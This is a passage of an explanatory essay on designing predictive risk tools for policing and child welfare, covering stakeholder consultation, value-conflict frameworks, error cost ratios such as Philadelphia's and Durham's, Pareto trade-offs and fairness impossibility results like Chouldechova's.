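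Cases were hard to compare when many features differed, even though the researchers had left out most of the more than 100 attributes used in real screening. For ethical reasons, they did not interview children or parents who had dealt with the county's child-welfare system. The study is good evidence that thoughtful people disagree about such cases and that a researcher can learn why, but it can't show what the families under investigation want.

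### Watching what people do

An exercise in the Milwaukee policing study revealed an aim that a direct question might have missed. Haque and colleagues gave each participant a map of crime hotspots and five circles, each the size of the area one patrol car could cover. The residents and technical experts mostly spread the circles out so that more neighbourhoods would see some police. The officers put theirs close together and asked for more circles, partly so that a second car could quickly reach an officer in trouble. All three groups would probably have said yes if an interviewer had asked whether patrols should be efficient.

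The interviews also showed mixed feelings within the groups. Many residents feared that police would use the map to raise money from speed traps and petty offences while more serious crime went on elsewhere. But several liked the idea of a public crime map, which could help them choose a house or a school district, and one offered to share personal data for it. Police also criticised the data. One officer described callers who report a man as suspicious just for "walking while black", and said the department still has to send someone. A city could miss this criticism if it asked only residents about bias in the records.

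With so few officers, the study could easily have missed a minority view. If one officer in ten holds some opinion, there is a 48% chance that a random group of seven will include nobody who holds it, and a 28% chance for a group of 12. Volunteers are not a random sample, so the real risk may be larger. The sample was also young, with 29 of the 60 participants aged 18 to 21. Small studies like this can show that an aim exists, but a city needs a survey to learn how many people share it.

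### How the question shapes the answer

Two studies of predictive tools in child welfare reached different conclusions after asking different questions. In one, from 2019, Anna Brown and colleagues worked with a child-welfare agency and gave families and workers scenarios about specific design choices. Participants saw considerable benefit in some uses of the tools, but they worried about bias and wanted a person to stay involved.

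Stapleton, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare*, worked independently of any agency and asked whether child welfare agencies should use predictive tools at all. They held seven online workshops with 35 people, mostly caseworkers and parents with experience of the system, including some who were both. After a ten-minute introduction to the models, each group spent an hour discussing the goals of an ideal system for protecting children, the pros and cons of prediction, and how workers should behave in an ideal system. The first and last topics did not mention prediction, which gave people room to raise other problems. Each person then wrote down at least four ideas for changing the models or the system. Each group combined its ideas into one list, but nobody had to agree with everything on it.

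Most participants opposed the current models because they thought the models made existing problems worse. In some of their alternatives, agencies would still use data, but to evaluate their own staff, to advise teachers and others legally required to report abuse on when a report is unnecessary, or to get resources to families before a child is harmed. Other suggestions needed little or no technology. Participants also proposed ways to limit the damage if agencies insisted on prediction.

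The two results are compatible, because someone can think that a tool should not exist and still prefer one version of it to another. A workshop about specific design choices will mostly record that preference. Asking an open question has its own risks. Stapleton and colleagues found 13 participants through an organisation for affected parents that also trains parent advocates, who may be more critical than other parents. Later groups could also read comments that earlier groups had left in a shared document. But surveys before and after the workshops showed no significant change in people's views, so the workshops probably did not create the opposition.

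The more serious gap is that the study included few people who had been in foster care or adopted. Such people may know what it is like when an agency fails to notice abuse. In the city, the equivalent would be consulting police officers and potential offenders at length but hardly speaking to anyone who had been shot.

Stapleton and colleagues held two workshops for parents only, with leaders of the parents' organisation helping to run them, so that nobody had to criticise caseworkers to their faces. The researchers also avoided asking for painful personal stories, although this meant they might miss relevant experiences.

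The city should ask the open question before asking about design choices. A resident who hears only "Should we visit 200 people or 500?" has no way to answer "none". The city should also test its wording by having a few people explain each question in their own words, since the 12 participants in the Allegheny study read the same sentence in several ways.

### Recording where aims clash

After the interviews, the city may have hundreds of remarks and need a way to see where they conflict. *Towards a multi-stakeholder value-based assessment framework for algorithmic systems* (Yurrita, Murray-Rust and colleagues, 2022) arranges 11 values in a circle, where neighbouring values share a motive and values on opposite sides tend to conflict. Privacy, security and performance sit opposite transparency and explainability. Values that concern everyone (the public interest, fairness and non-discrimination)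 sit opposite those that protect the individual (the ability to contest a decision, human control and human agency).

A team using the circle chooses the values that matter for its project and breaks each one into criteria. For privacy, one criterion is that people consent to the use of their data. The team then picks something observable for each criterion, which may be a number, a working practice or a document such as a signed consent form. Finally, it decides who should discuss the conflicts and how to explain the system to each of them. A developer might examine the model with a software tool, while a person the model scores gets a plain explanation of their score.

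The paper's example is a model that accepts or rejects applications for life insurance. A rejected applicant may want to know why, but some explanation methods compare the applicant with people in the training data, which could expose those people's medical details. The city would have the same problem if it explained a man's score by showing him the records of similar men.

Yurrita and colleagues drew their values from published statements of AI ethics and have not yet validated the framework in different settings. The circle also sets some pairs of values in opposition before anyone has looked at a design. Hayes and colleagues, who map seven values for justice and security (accuracy, autonomy, privacy, fairness, ownership, accountability and transparency), find no inherent conflict between them. In their view, conflicts arise when designers try to realise the values in a particular system,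 and a different design may remove those conflicts.

Their map has lines for support as well as for conflict, which helps a designer see what else a trade-off would affect. Suppose the city wants more transparency and accountability. The map shows that these can conflict with privacy, and also with ownership, because a supplier may want to keep its model secret. Privacy also supports fairness and the autonomy of people in the data, so a city that gives up privacy may lose some of those too. Publishing the list of scores would expose everyone on it. Letting an outside auditor inspect the list would provide much of the accountability while exposing people less. This is a good reason to record each conflict next to the design that causes it, rather than writing "privacy versus transparency" and treating the conflict as permanent.

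A more ambitious method gives each conflict a number. Pfister, Breu and Vierhauser (2026), in *HM-Req*, designed one for systems that monitor people at work. It uses a map by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose theory also inspired the circle of 11 values. Schwartz placed 56 human values on a flat surface, with compatible values close together and opposed values far apart. For each requirement, every stakeholder picks a value from the map and writes a sentence explaining the choice. If two stakeholders pick values at the points (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂), the distance between them is

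d = √( (x₁ − x₂)² + (y₁ − y₂)² )

The software rescales this distance to a score between 0 (no conflict) and 1 (maximum conflict).

In the worked example, a factory tracks workers by GPS in dangerous areas. A worker picks freedom because they don't want the system to identify them. A manager picks authority because the system could show who was responsible for an accident. The product owner, who wants to keep workers safe, picks health. The worker and manager pair scores 0.55, in the top quarter of possible scores, while the manager and product owner pair scores about 0.27.

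Pfister and colleagues call the score a naïve heuristic and warn that it does not measure whether a requirement is ethical. They want teams to use it to decide which conflicts to discuss first, but never to resolve one automatically. People may still disagree about a requirement with a low score, and a requirement with a high score may still be acceptable.

The city tool shows why the warning is necessary. Suppose a potential offender's mother and his partner both pick security when asked about prosecutors' access to his score. The distance between their values is zero, even though the mother wants to block access and the partner wants to allow it. This distance compares the labels people choose, not the designs they would accept. The sentences they write are more useful. In the factory, for instance, the worker's sentence suggests a sensor that detects a person in the danger zone without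 identifying them, which might satisfy the worker and the product owner, though not the manager.

There is little evidence for the method so far. In a survey of 17 people, mostly researchers and engineers, 16 thought the software could be useful. Nobody has yet shown that its scores match real stakeholders' disagreements.

### Simulated stakeholders

Interviews take time, and a designer may want to hear objections before there is anything to show the public. Han and Martelaro (2026), in *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration*, built an AI agent that generates such objections. They asked 45 design students to improve a city website where residents report problems such as potholes. After a first draft, one group reviewed its work unaided, another followed written prompts about conflicts between stakeholders, and the third received four objections from the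 agent, each in the name of a stakeholder. Students in the third group marked which objections were useful, told the agent where they wanted more criticism, and received four more. Everyone then revised their draft.

| Group | New ideas added | Ideas edited | How far students reconsidered what makes a design effective (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided review | 2.13 | 0.53 | 4.00 |
| Written prompts | 0.80 | 1.60 | 5.47 |
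| AI agent | 1.27 | 1.93 | 5.47 |

The figures are averages per student, except the last column, which is an average rating. Students with either kind of help edited significantly more ideas than those with none. The agent's small lead over the written prompts was not statistically significant, so a sheet of good questions may provide much of the benefit. But the prompts seemed to discourage new ideas, and three students who used them neither added nor revised anything. The agent's objections were more specific. When it pointed out that some older people don't use smartphones or computers, one student changed a chatbot that answered every question into one that passed people on to the city's call centre.

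Simulated stakeholders are therefore useful for preparing to meet real ones. A police analyst could use an agent to find the obvious objections to the city tool and avoid wasting residents' time on them. This would also spare people with painful experiences from explaining the basics again.

AI agents can't replace real stakeholders. Han and Martelaro acknowledge this, because their agent can't show how common or important a concern is, or whether it comes from anyone's experience. The agent ran on GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, and a newer one might produce more convincing arguments. But it still wouldn't have heard from the man with a score what happened when the police came to his door, and it couldn't agree to a compromise on his behalf.

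The experiment measured how students changed their designs and what they thought of those designs, but no residents judged whether the new designs were better. Students could also tell the agent which of their ideas to leave alone, and 11 of the 15 did, but real residents would not accept such limits. Some students felt more confident because their ideas had survived the agent's criticism, which is worrying if that confidence makes a designer less likely to consult the public.

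### Demands that fit no model

Some of what people ask for can't be expressed as a term in an objective function. Residents in Milwaukee wanted police reports that matched the videos bystanders had taken. Officers there wanted to know why crime was rising on a particular street, which a map of hotspots doesn't explain. Many participants in the child-welfare workshops wanted changes to the system unrelated to prediction.

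A design team may be tempted to leave such demands out because it can't act on them. It may instead turn them into something it can build. Distrust of the police, for example, becomes a request for "transparency", and the city responds with a web page about how the score works. Changing a demand in this way is arguably worse than ignoring it, since officials can then claim to have met it.

People whose demands go unanswered may try to stop the project. Stapleton and colleagues report that parents and teachers in St. Paul, Minnesota, organised against an algorithm for assessing which children were at risk of ending up in the juvenile justice system, and blocked it. That algorithm was closely related to the city tool.

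The police department should therefore keep two lists. The first would hold requests that a change to the tool could satisfy, such as ignoring arrests that ended without a charge. The second would hold requests that no version of the tool could satisfy, including the request not to build it, and record how many and what kinds of people made each one. The department should send the second list to the city council, which can cancel the tool, before asking residents about cut-offs.

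## Setting the cost of each kind of error before training

If the council approves the project, the city has to decide how high a person's risk must be before anyone acts on it. That threshold depends on the cost ratio, R, which is how many times worse the city considers missing an offender than wrongly flagging someone.

Suppose a person has a probability p of committing serious violence. Count the harm of a wrong flag as 1, so that a missed offender costs R. Flagging the person is a mistake only if they would not have offended, so its expected cost is 1 − p. Leaving them unflagged is a mistake only if they would have, so its expected cost is pR. The city should flag the person when pR is larger than 1 − p, which is the same as

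p > 1 / (1 + R)

*The use of cost information when defining critical values* (Seed, 2009) applies this rule to a murder forecast with a cost ratio of 10. The cut-off is 1/11, or about 9.1%. For someone at exactly that risk, a 1-in-11 chance of an error costing 10 balances a 10-in-11 chance of an error costing 1.

An invented group of 1,000 people shows how much depends on R. The tool estimates a 5% risk for 600 of them, 20% for 300 and 60% for 100. If these predictions are right on average, 150 people will offend.

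| Cost ratio R | Cut-off | People flagged | Wrongly flagged | Offenders missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90.9% | 0 | 0 | 150 |
| 1 | 50% | 100 | 40 | 90 |
| 10 | 9.1% | 400 | 280 | 30 |

The predictions are the same in every row. The list changes only when R passes 0.67, 4 or 19, and above 19 the tool flags everyone. Officials therefore don't need to agree on whether a missed offender is 8 or 12 times as bad as a wrong flag, since both values produce the same list. But choosing 5 instead of 3 means another 300 people get a visit. A real tool has many more levels of risk, so its list would change more gradually.

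A team may set R to 1 without noticing. *Using Regression Kernels to Forecast A Failure to Appear in Court* (2014) points out that researchers who accept the default settings of the usual software treat the two errors as equally costly, which is rarely what the people using the forecasts want.

### Whose losses the ratio counts

R is everyone's total loss from a missed offender divided by everyone's total loss from a wrong flag. This one number therefore combines the losses of most of the groups in the city's stakeholder table.

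Suppose the city measures each loss in points. When an offender is missed, victims lose 60 points, frightened residents lose 15 and officials who take the blame lose 25. When a wrong flag leads only to a visit, the person flagged loses 6 points, the family loses 3 and the police department loses 1. The next table shows what happens to the same 1,000 people when the city counts different losses.

| Losses counted | Missed offender | Wrong flag | R | Cut-off | People flagged |
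|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's | 100 | 10 | 10 | 9.1% | 400 |
| Everyone's, except officials' blame | 75 | 10 | 7.5 | 11.8% | 400 |
| Only those of officials and the department | 25 | 1 | 25 | 3.8% | 1,000 |

A department that considered only its own losses, which come mostly from missed offenders, would flag all 1,000 people. The Pennsylvania Gazette describes Michael Eric Ballard, who killed four people after a parole board underestimated how dangerous he was. A case like that puts pressure on officials to overestimate danger instead. The fear of blame is a real loss to them, but sparing an official embarrassment hardly seems a good reason to send police to a stranger's door. The city should leave this loss out when it weighs the two kinds of error, or at least list it separately.

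Harm to victims can result from either kind of error. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen (2023), in *Making a Murderer*, argue that risk tools may affect whether people reoffend. Russell (2021), in *The Limits of Computation in Solving Equity Trade-Offs*, cites a study of 40,000 young people in Florida that is consistent with this. Young people whom a tool rated low-risk but the authorities still placed in residential facilities went on to more arrests than similar young people who stayed at home. They did worse even than high-risk young people who stayed at home. If a wrong flag can turn someone into an offender, its cost includes the harm to that person's future victims. Counting victims only when the tool misses someone would then set the cost of a miss too high relative to the cost of a wrong flag.

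### How Philadelphia arrived at ten to one

The criminologist Richard Berk has done much to persuade justice agencies to state a cost ratio before anyone trains a model. In 2005 Philadelphia's Adult Probation and Parole Department asked his university to forecast which of its clients would commit murder. The department had about 50,000 clients, and a typical officer supervised 150 to 200, so most clients saw their officer once a month. The department wanted to concentrate its help and supervision on the few most dangerous clients.

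*Forecasting murder within a population of probationers and parolees* (Berk, Sherman and colleagues, 2009) describes several conversations with the department's officials about the cost of errors. The officials thought that missing a future murderer would be very costly. They were not very troubled by wrong flags, because the main cost was extra services that might be a good idea anyway. When the researchers pushed for a number, the officials generally agreed that missing a murderer was about 10 times as costly as a wrong flag.

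The researchers then trained a random forest, a model that combines the predictions of hundreds of decision trees. They adjusted the mix of cases from which each tree learned, by trial and error, until the model produced roughly ten wrong flags for every miss. Ratios between 7 to 1 and 12 to 1 changed the results too little for the officials to object. On the half of the data set aside for testing, the model flagged 2,340 people. Of these, 147 were charged with murder or attempted murder within two years, and 2,193 were not. The model missed another 198 people who were charged.

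Seed objected, correctly, that a ratio of error counts is not a cost ratio. If a miss costs ten times as much as a wrong flag, these errors cost 2,193 + 10 × 198 = 4,173. Flagging nobody would have cost only 3,450 (Seed gives 3,480, having counted three offenders too many). Only 6.3% of the people flagged went on to face a charge, but at a ratio of 10, flagging someone is worthwhile only if their risk is above 9.1%. The cost ratio determines whether to flag one more person, while the error counts are totals for the whole group. In the invented group, every cost ratio between 4 and 19 produces the same 280 wrong flags and 30 misses, or about nine to one.

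Seed wanted the department to flag some people, and suggested that the officials' ratio of 10 might be too low. The list makes sense only if a missed murderer is at least 15 times as bad as a wrong flag. The officials might well have agreed to 15, but they had said 10. It would have been clearer to ask whether they would accept 15 wrong flags for each offender the model caught.

The researchers took their ratio from administrators. Yet either error could seriously harm the department's own clients, who in 2006 made up 22% of the people arrested for murder in Philadelphia and 16% of the people murdered. According to *Nested Conformal Prediction Sets for Classification with Applications to Probation Data* (2021), stakeholders usually agree on relative costs quickly, though different groups might well choose different ratios. Quick agreement within one office is weak evidence that a wider group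 would agree.

The department later replaced the murder forecast with a broader tool that sorts everyone starting probation into high, moderate or low risk. High risk means the person is likely to commit murder, attempted murder, aggravated assault, rape or arson. The National Institute of Justice's *Predicting Recidivism Risk* (2013) reports that officials chose a ratio of 2.6 this time. Geoffrey Barnes, one of the two researchers who built the tool, said the choice belonged to the agency's leaders because they have to live with the consequences of any error, but the people on probation have to live with them too.

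After weeks of studying caseloads and staffing, the officials also decided that about 15% of probationers should count as high-risk. An agency can't choose this share and the cost ratio R independently. If the imagined city has enough staff to visit only 100 of the 1,000 people, it is acting as if R were somewhere between 0.67 and 4, whatever its officials say about the harm of a murder. The ratio is then the result of a shortage of social workers, and the council should know this when it votes on the budget.

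### The errors Durham police chose to avoid

Police in Durham, in northern England, used a similar model until 2021 to advise custody officers, who decide what happens to people after arrest. The Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) forecast whether a suspect would commit a serious offence within two years (high risk), only lesser offences (moderate) or none (low). Urwin (2016), in *Algorithmic Forecasting of Offender Dangerousness for Police Custody Officers*, tested it on all 14,882 of the force's custody decisions from 2013. The table shows the percentage of decisions in each category.

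| Forecast | Serious offence followed | Lesser offence followed | No offence followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 6.3% | 10.0% | 2.2% |
| Moderate | 4.9% | 32.5% | 13.6% |
| Low | 0.7% | 5.8% | 24.0% |

Urwin, who was the force's head of criminal justice, writes that the force decides the cost ratios. The University of Cambridge's *Helping police make custody decisions using artificial intelligence* likewise says that its researchers built HART in consultation with the police. Nothing in Urwin's account suggests that suspects, victims or residents had a say. The force most wanted to avoid giving a low rating to someone who then committed a serious offence, which Urwin calls a "very dangerous" error. A high rating for someone who did not offend at all was a "very cautious" error. In the data the researchers used to build HART, there were 2.2 very cautious errors for every very dangerous one.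 In the 2013 data there were 3.1 because offending had changed, although nobody had decided to change the balance.

Urwin concludes that the force could be 98% sure that the worst error would not happen. This is true of the people HART rated low, 2.4% of whom went on to commit a serious offence. But no serious offence followed 88% of all the decisions in the test, so the improvement is from 88% to 98%. HART also rated nearly half of those who did go on to commit a serious offence as moderate or low, and two-thirds of its high ratings were wrong.

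Urwin examined three of the very dangerous errors. In two, the police arrested the person for a sexual offence but took no further action, and in the third, a court found the person not guilty. Three cases prove little, but they show that the error the force feared most could include cases where the person had done nothing.

The word "cautious" reflects the police's point of view. *Algorithmic risk assessment policing models* (Oswald, Grace and colleagues, 2018) explains that a moderate rating made a suspect eligible for Checkpoint, a programme that let people avoid prosecution. If HART gave a high rating to someone who would have committed only a lesser offence, that person could therefore lose the chance to stay out of court. This error accounted for 10% of all decisions in the test, and Urwin's scheme treats it as one of the milder errors.

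Custody officers' own forecasts did not reflect the force's stated preference. In 888 cases from 2016, officers rated 6% of suspects high-risk, while HART rated 15% high-risk. Officers chose "moderate" nearly two-thirds of the time, perhaps because that forecast is the least likely to be badly wrong. Oswald and colleagues, who include Urwin and Barnes, propose that a police force using such a tool be required to justify any extra caution about false negatives. HART profiled more than 12,000 people, according to Fair Trials' *FOI reveals over 12,000 people profiled by flawed Durham police*, so Durham's justification would have affected many people.

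### Can the analyst stay out of it?

Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that this risk makes value judgements part of science. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has judged the evidence strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. A company should require stronger evidence that a medicine is not poisonous than that a batch of belt buckles is not faulty. By the same reasoning, an analyst who labels a man a potential offender has decided how much risk of wronging him is acceptable.

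Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists can report the probability of a hypothesis instead of accepting or rejecting it, and leave the decision to whoever has to act. One hypothesis can affect many decisions, and no single standard of evidence would suit them all. In the city, the analyst would report that a man has a 20% risk, and the council would decide whether 20% justifies a visit.

This is good advice for anyone building such a tool. Seed recommends models that give each person a probability, partly because officials can then change the ratio easily. *Risk assessment tools in policing contexts* (Kent, Fazel and colleagues, 2026) recommends that developers report a tool's accuracy at every possible cut-off, so that officials can choose one to suit the decision. Berk's method is less flexible because the ratio is built into its forecasts, so officials who change their minds may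 need a new model. But setting the ratio before training makes officials commit to it before they see who is on the list. A city could get both benefits by recording the ratio first and then training a model that reports probabilities.

Jeffrey's reply also doesn't specify who "others" should be. *Accuracy and Fairness for Juvenile Justice Risks Assessments* (2017) says that statisticians can document the trade-offs but that stakeholders must balance them through legal and legislative procedures. In Philadelphia, several conversations with administrators took the place of those procedures.

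An analyst who lets others set the cut-off still has to make some value judgements. *On Predicting Recidivism* (Biddle, 2020) applies the argument about inductive risk to tools that predict reoffending, and extends it to the many trade-offs their designers make. In the Philadelphia forecast, for example, Berk and colleagues predicted charges rather than convictions, because prosecutors often have to drop murder cases when frightened witnesses stay away. This choice risked treating innocent people as murderers, but using convictions would have risked treating murderers as innocent. The researchers had to accept one of these risks before the model could produce any probability.

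Rudner had also anticipated the reply. A scientist who reports a risk of 20% has accepted the hypothesis that 20% is the right figure, and could be wrong about that too. This matters in practice for rare crimes, because an error of three percentage points could move someone across a 9% cut-off. So Jeffrey's division of labour works for the cut-off, but the city also needs to let people outside the analyst's office question the choice of outcome.

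### Visits, supervision and jail

A wrong flag does more harm when it leads to a harsher action, so one ratio cannot suit every use of a score. Kent and colleagues suggest that many false positives may be acceptable in a tool that offers extra protection to people at risk of domestic abuse, but unacceptable in one that decides who stays in jail before trial. The ratios that American agencies and researchers have used fit this pattern. *Almost Politically Acceptable Criminal Justice Risk Assessment* (2019), for example, uses a provisional ratio from officials responsible for arraignments, the hearings at which a court first deals with a charge.

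| Forecast | Likely result of a flag | R | Cut-off | Source of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murder by people on probation or parole | More services and supervision | 10 | 9% | Probation administrators |
| Serious crime by people on probation | Closer supervision | 2.6 | 28% | Probation officials |
| New arrest after arraignment | Detention instead of release | 1 | 50% | Arraignment officials |
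| Failure to appear in court | Jail | 0.5 | 67% | Researchers, to reflect stakeholders' preferences |

The cut-offs come from the formula and are only rough for the second and third tools, which sort people into three groups. The crimes also differ, and murder would justify a higher ratio than a missed court date whatever the action. For the last ratio, the researchers weighted a wrong flag twice as heavily as a miss because the jail was short of space. This happened to protect defendants, but a new jail would remove the reason for it, even though detention would be just as hard on someone who would have come to court.

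Offering support instead of detention shifts the burden of a false positive from the person flagged to other people. In Philadelphia, officers in the special unit for potential murderers had fewer than 20 clients each, and could offer therapy and help with health, literacy and job skills. A person who was never going to kill anyone might welcome that help, but it used the department's money and left other clients to share the remaining officers. Kent and colleagues similarly note that false positives can draw scarce specialists away from people who need them.

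Support can also carry a penalty. The National Institute of Justice notes that everyone rated high by Philadelphia's later tool had to follow the same stricter rules and was equally likely to be punished for breaking them. Someone on probation can go to prison for missing an appointment, and more appointments mean more chances to miss one. In the imagined city, prosecutors' access to the scores has a similar effect. If their access raises the cost of a wrong flag from 10 points to 50, R falls from 10 to 2, the cut-off rises from 9% to 33%, and the list shrinks from 400 people to 100. Blocking that access would let the city offer help to 300 more people with the same level of concern about wrong flags.

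The formula has so far assumed that flagging an offender prevents the crime. The Bureau of Justice Assistance, an American government agency, makes the same assumption when it describes Philadelphia's choice as one between somebody's death and supervision that somebody else did not need. Suppose instead that a visit prevents only a share s of the offences. The rule becomes

p > 1 / (1 + sR)

If R is 10 and visits prevent one offence in five, the cut-off is 33%, and the city should visit 100 people instead of 400. Visits would have to prevent more than 40% of offences to justify including people with a 20% risk. Detention prevents a larger share of offences, at least while it lasts, which lowers the cut-off, but the greater harm to people wrongly detained raises it. Berk and colleagues did not know whether extra services would prevent any murders, and proposed a randomised trial to find out.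 Until a city has such evidence, its cost ratio reflects what it would gain if the programme worked.

Philadelphia's judges asked to see the murder forecasts when they set bail. At the time, about 6,000 people were in jail awaiting trial and 30,000 were free as a result of bail decisions. In the test, 94% of the people the model flagged faced no charge of murder or attempted murder in the next two years. The probation officials who chose the ratio between the two kinds of error had accepted wrong flags on the understanding that these would mainly mean providing extra services. A judge who used the same flags to refuse bail would jail about 15 people for each one who went on to face such a charge.

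## Comparing models that favour different groups

Officials who fix the cost ratio R before training commit to a number without seeing its effects. The alternative is to leave R open, train several models that balance the errors differently, and show everyone the results. A resident who can't say whether missing an offender is four or seven times as bad as wrongly flagging someone may still know which of two outcomes they prefer.

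### The trade-off curve

Suppose the city's analysts produce five designs for the same 10,000 people, of whom 200 will commit serious violence. Designs A and B are the two from the first weighted-sum example. The last column gives the cost ratios at which each of the six options has the lowest total cost.

| Option | People flagged | Wrongly flagged | Offenders missed | Lowest cost when R is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
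| Flag nobody | 0 | 0 | 200 | Below 1.5 |
| C | 100 | 60 | 160 | 1.5 to 4 |
| B | 200 | 140 | 140 | 4 to 6.5 |
| D | 265 | 200 | 135 | Never |
| A | 500 | 400 | 100 | Above 6.5 |
| E | 500 | 410 | 110 | Never |

Design E makes more errors of both kinds than A, so nobody who cares only about these errors has a reason to choose it over A. One design dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one, so A dominates E. Removing every dominated design leaves the trade-off curve, or Pareto frontier. From any point on this curve, the city can wrongly flag fewer people only by missing more offenders.

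Design D is on the curve, but no cost ratio would select it, so officials who fixed R in advance would never have considered it. A council might like D as a compromise between A and B, but a lottery would be a better one. If the city used A's list with a probability of 23% and B's list otherwise, it would average 200 wrong flags and about 131 missed offenders.

*First-See-Then-Design* (Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues, 2026) works out when rules that involve chance extend the trade-off curve. The researchers randomised decisions for people near the cut-off, using five data sets about lending, hiring and sepsis. This often helped when fairness meant equal benefits for different groups, but made little difference when it meant doing the best for the worst-off group. They leave open whether such a rule is morally acceptable. A man visited by police because of a random draw might reasonably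 object, even if the draw reduces errors on average.

### Letting people pick a model

In *Keeping Designers in the Loop*, Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2020) developed a method for people without technical training to explore the trade-off curve. Once a team has agreed on its goals and a measure for each, developers train a family of models along the curve and build a screen on which people can move from one model to another and watch the results change.

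They tried it on predictions of reoffending. The goals were to detain few people who would not reoffend, to release few who would, and to treat demographic groups alike. For race, the researchers took 1,500 Black and 1,500 White defendants from data that ProPublica had published on COMPAS. Moving the cut-off traded false positives for false negatives. To measure unfairness, they counted the errors in each group and defined the disparity as

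max( |FP₁ − FP₀|, |FN₁ − FN₀| )

Here FP₁ and FN₁ are the numbers of false positives and false negatives in one group, and FP₀ and FN₀ are those in the other. An algorithm then searched for models in which neither the disparity nor the total number of errors could fall without the other rising. At one cut-off, reducing the disparity from 158 to 21 raised the total number of errors from 1,253 to 1,651, or about three extra errors for each unit of disparity removed.

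Yu and colleagues used counts because they are easier to explain than rates. Counts work when the groups are the same size, but the city's districts differ in size. If the tool wrongly flags 100 people in a district of 1,000 and 100 in a district of 9,000, the disparity in counts is zero, but a resident of the smaller district is nine times as likely to be wrongly flagged.

The researchers recruited 301 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and analysed the answers of 286. One group answered questions with no screen to help them. A second used a screen that showed each defendant as a dot, and a third used one that gave the same results in words. People with no screen got 36.7% of the questions about trade-offs right, compared with 55.8% for people with the dots and 65.6% for people with the text. There were only two such questions, and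 people with a screen could use it while answering, so the scores partly reflect having the numbers in front of them. All three groups rated their own understanding about equally, which suggests that people who hadn't seen the trade-offs were unaware of the gaps in their understanding.

The participants who had a screen also chose the model closest to their values, and their choices varied widely. On the balance between false positives and false negatives, 29.4% picked the model in the middle, which made the fewest errors overall. Most of the others preferred to reduce false negatives, though the paper describes this as a preference for releasing people, which would be the opposite. On fairness, 21.8% picked the model with the smallest disparity and 16.8% picked the one with the fewest errors.

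After using the screens, 47.4% of these participants changed how much they trusted such predictions, and slightly more lost trust than gained it. One lost trust after realising that the settings "can be adjusted to create almost any type of results". That fairly describes choosing a model, and a city that publishes its options should expect some residents to reach the same conclusion.

### Which error each group watches

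The online participants had nothing to gain or lose, but people with a stake tend to watch one measure more closely than the rest. Narayanan (2018), in *21 fairness definitions and their politics*, argued that each mathematical definition of fairness reflects values, and that technical work can't settle which definition is right. The tutorial linked measures to the people likely to care about them, such as false positives to defendants, who would be most concerned about them. The table extends this idea to the city.

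| Stakeholder | Question | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Officer or judge | Of the people flagged, how many will offend? | Positive predictive value (PPV) |
| Person who will not offend | How likely is the tool to flag me anyway? | False positive rate (FPR) |
| Possible victim | Of the people who will offend, how many does it miss? | False negative rate (FNR) |
| Resident of a heavily policed district | Does the tool flag more of us than of others? | Share of each group flagged |

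The first two questions sound alike but concern different sets of people. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) explains that a decision-maker knows the prediction but not what will happen, so it makes sense for a judge to consider everyone with the same flag together. The person being judged wants the same treatment as others who behave the same way. An officer can be right that a flag means the same in every district even if, as a resident points out, innocent people in one district are flagged more often.

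The pairing is only a starting point, because someone like the young man in Chicago, who had been shot and also had a high score, would have reason to care about both errors.

### Why some demands cannot all be met

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that these measures constrain one another. Take a group of N people and let p be its base rate, the share who will offend. Then pN people will offend, and the tool catches pN(1 − FNR) of them. PPV is the share of flagged people who will offend, so there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags for every correct one. Multiplying gives the number of wrong flags. Dividing that by the (1 − p)N people who will not offend gives the false positive rate:

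FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose the city insists that a flag be equally reliable in two groups (equal PPV) and that the tool miss the same share of offenders in each (equal FNR). If the groups' base rates differ, their false positive rates must also differ, unless the tool never flags anyone wrongly or catches nobody.

The next table works this out for two groups of 1,400 people, with a PPV of 70% and an FNR of 40%.

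| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Will offend | 700 | 420 |
| Offenders caught | 420 | 252 |
| People flagged | 600 | 360 |
| Wrongly flagged | 180 | 108 |
| Will not offend | 700 | 980 |
| False positive rate | 26% | 11% |

The city could bring the first group's false positive rate down to 11%, but either the tool's miss rate or the reliability of its flags would have to change for that group. If 70% of the people flagged in the group still offended, the tool would have to miss 520 of the group's 700 offenders instead of 280. Alternatively, a more accurate model for that group might still miss only 280, but then 84% of the people flagged in the first group would offend, compared with 70% in the second. Officers would have a reason to treat two people with the same flag differently.

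This was the problem in the dispute over COMPAS. ProPublica found a false positive rate of 44.9% for Black defendants and 23.5% for White defendants. The developer replied, also correctly, that a high score was about equally reliable for both groups. In the data Chouldechova analysed from Broward County, Florida, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants reoffended. If PPV and FNR were equal across the groups, the formula would give Black defendants a false positive rate 1.6 times that of White defendants. The actual ratio was 1.9, so the base rates don't explain the whole gap. The ratio was higher partly because COMPAS missed a smaller share of Black reoffenders (28%, against 48% of White reoffenders).

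In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result for scores with no cut-off. They asked that a score of 20% mean a 20% chance of offending in both groups, that future offenders have the same average score in both, and that people who won't offend also have the same average score in both. All three can hold only if the tool predicts perfectly or the base rates are equal, and can nearly hold only if one of those conditions nearly holds. The proof doesn't depend on how the scores are produced, so it applies equally to human judges. A city that replaces its tool with officers' judgment will have the same conflict, but no scores with which to measure it.

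These proofs take the recorded base rates as given. *21 fairness definitions and their politics* (2019), a set of notes on Narayanan's tutorial, lists three common reasons why recorded rates differ: faulty measurement, historical prejudice and intrinsic differences. If police are more likely to arrest offenders in one district than in another, the recorded rates will differ even if residents behave identically. A flag could then predict arrest equally well in both districts but predict crime better in one than in the other, and the formula can't be used to decide whether to trust the arrest data.

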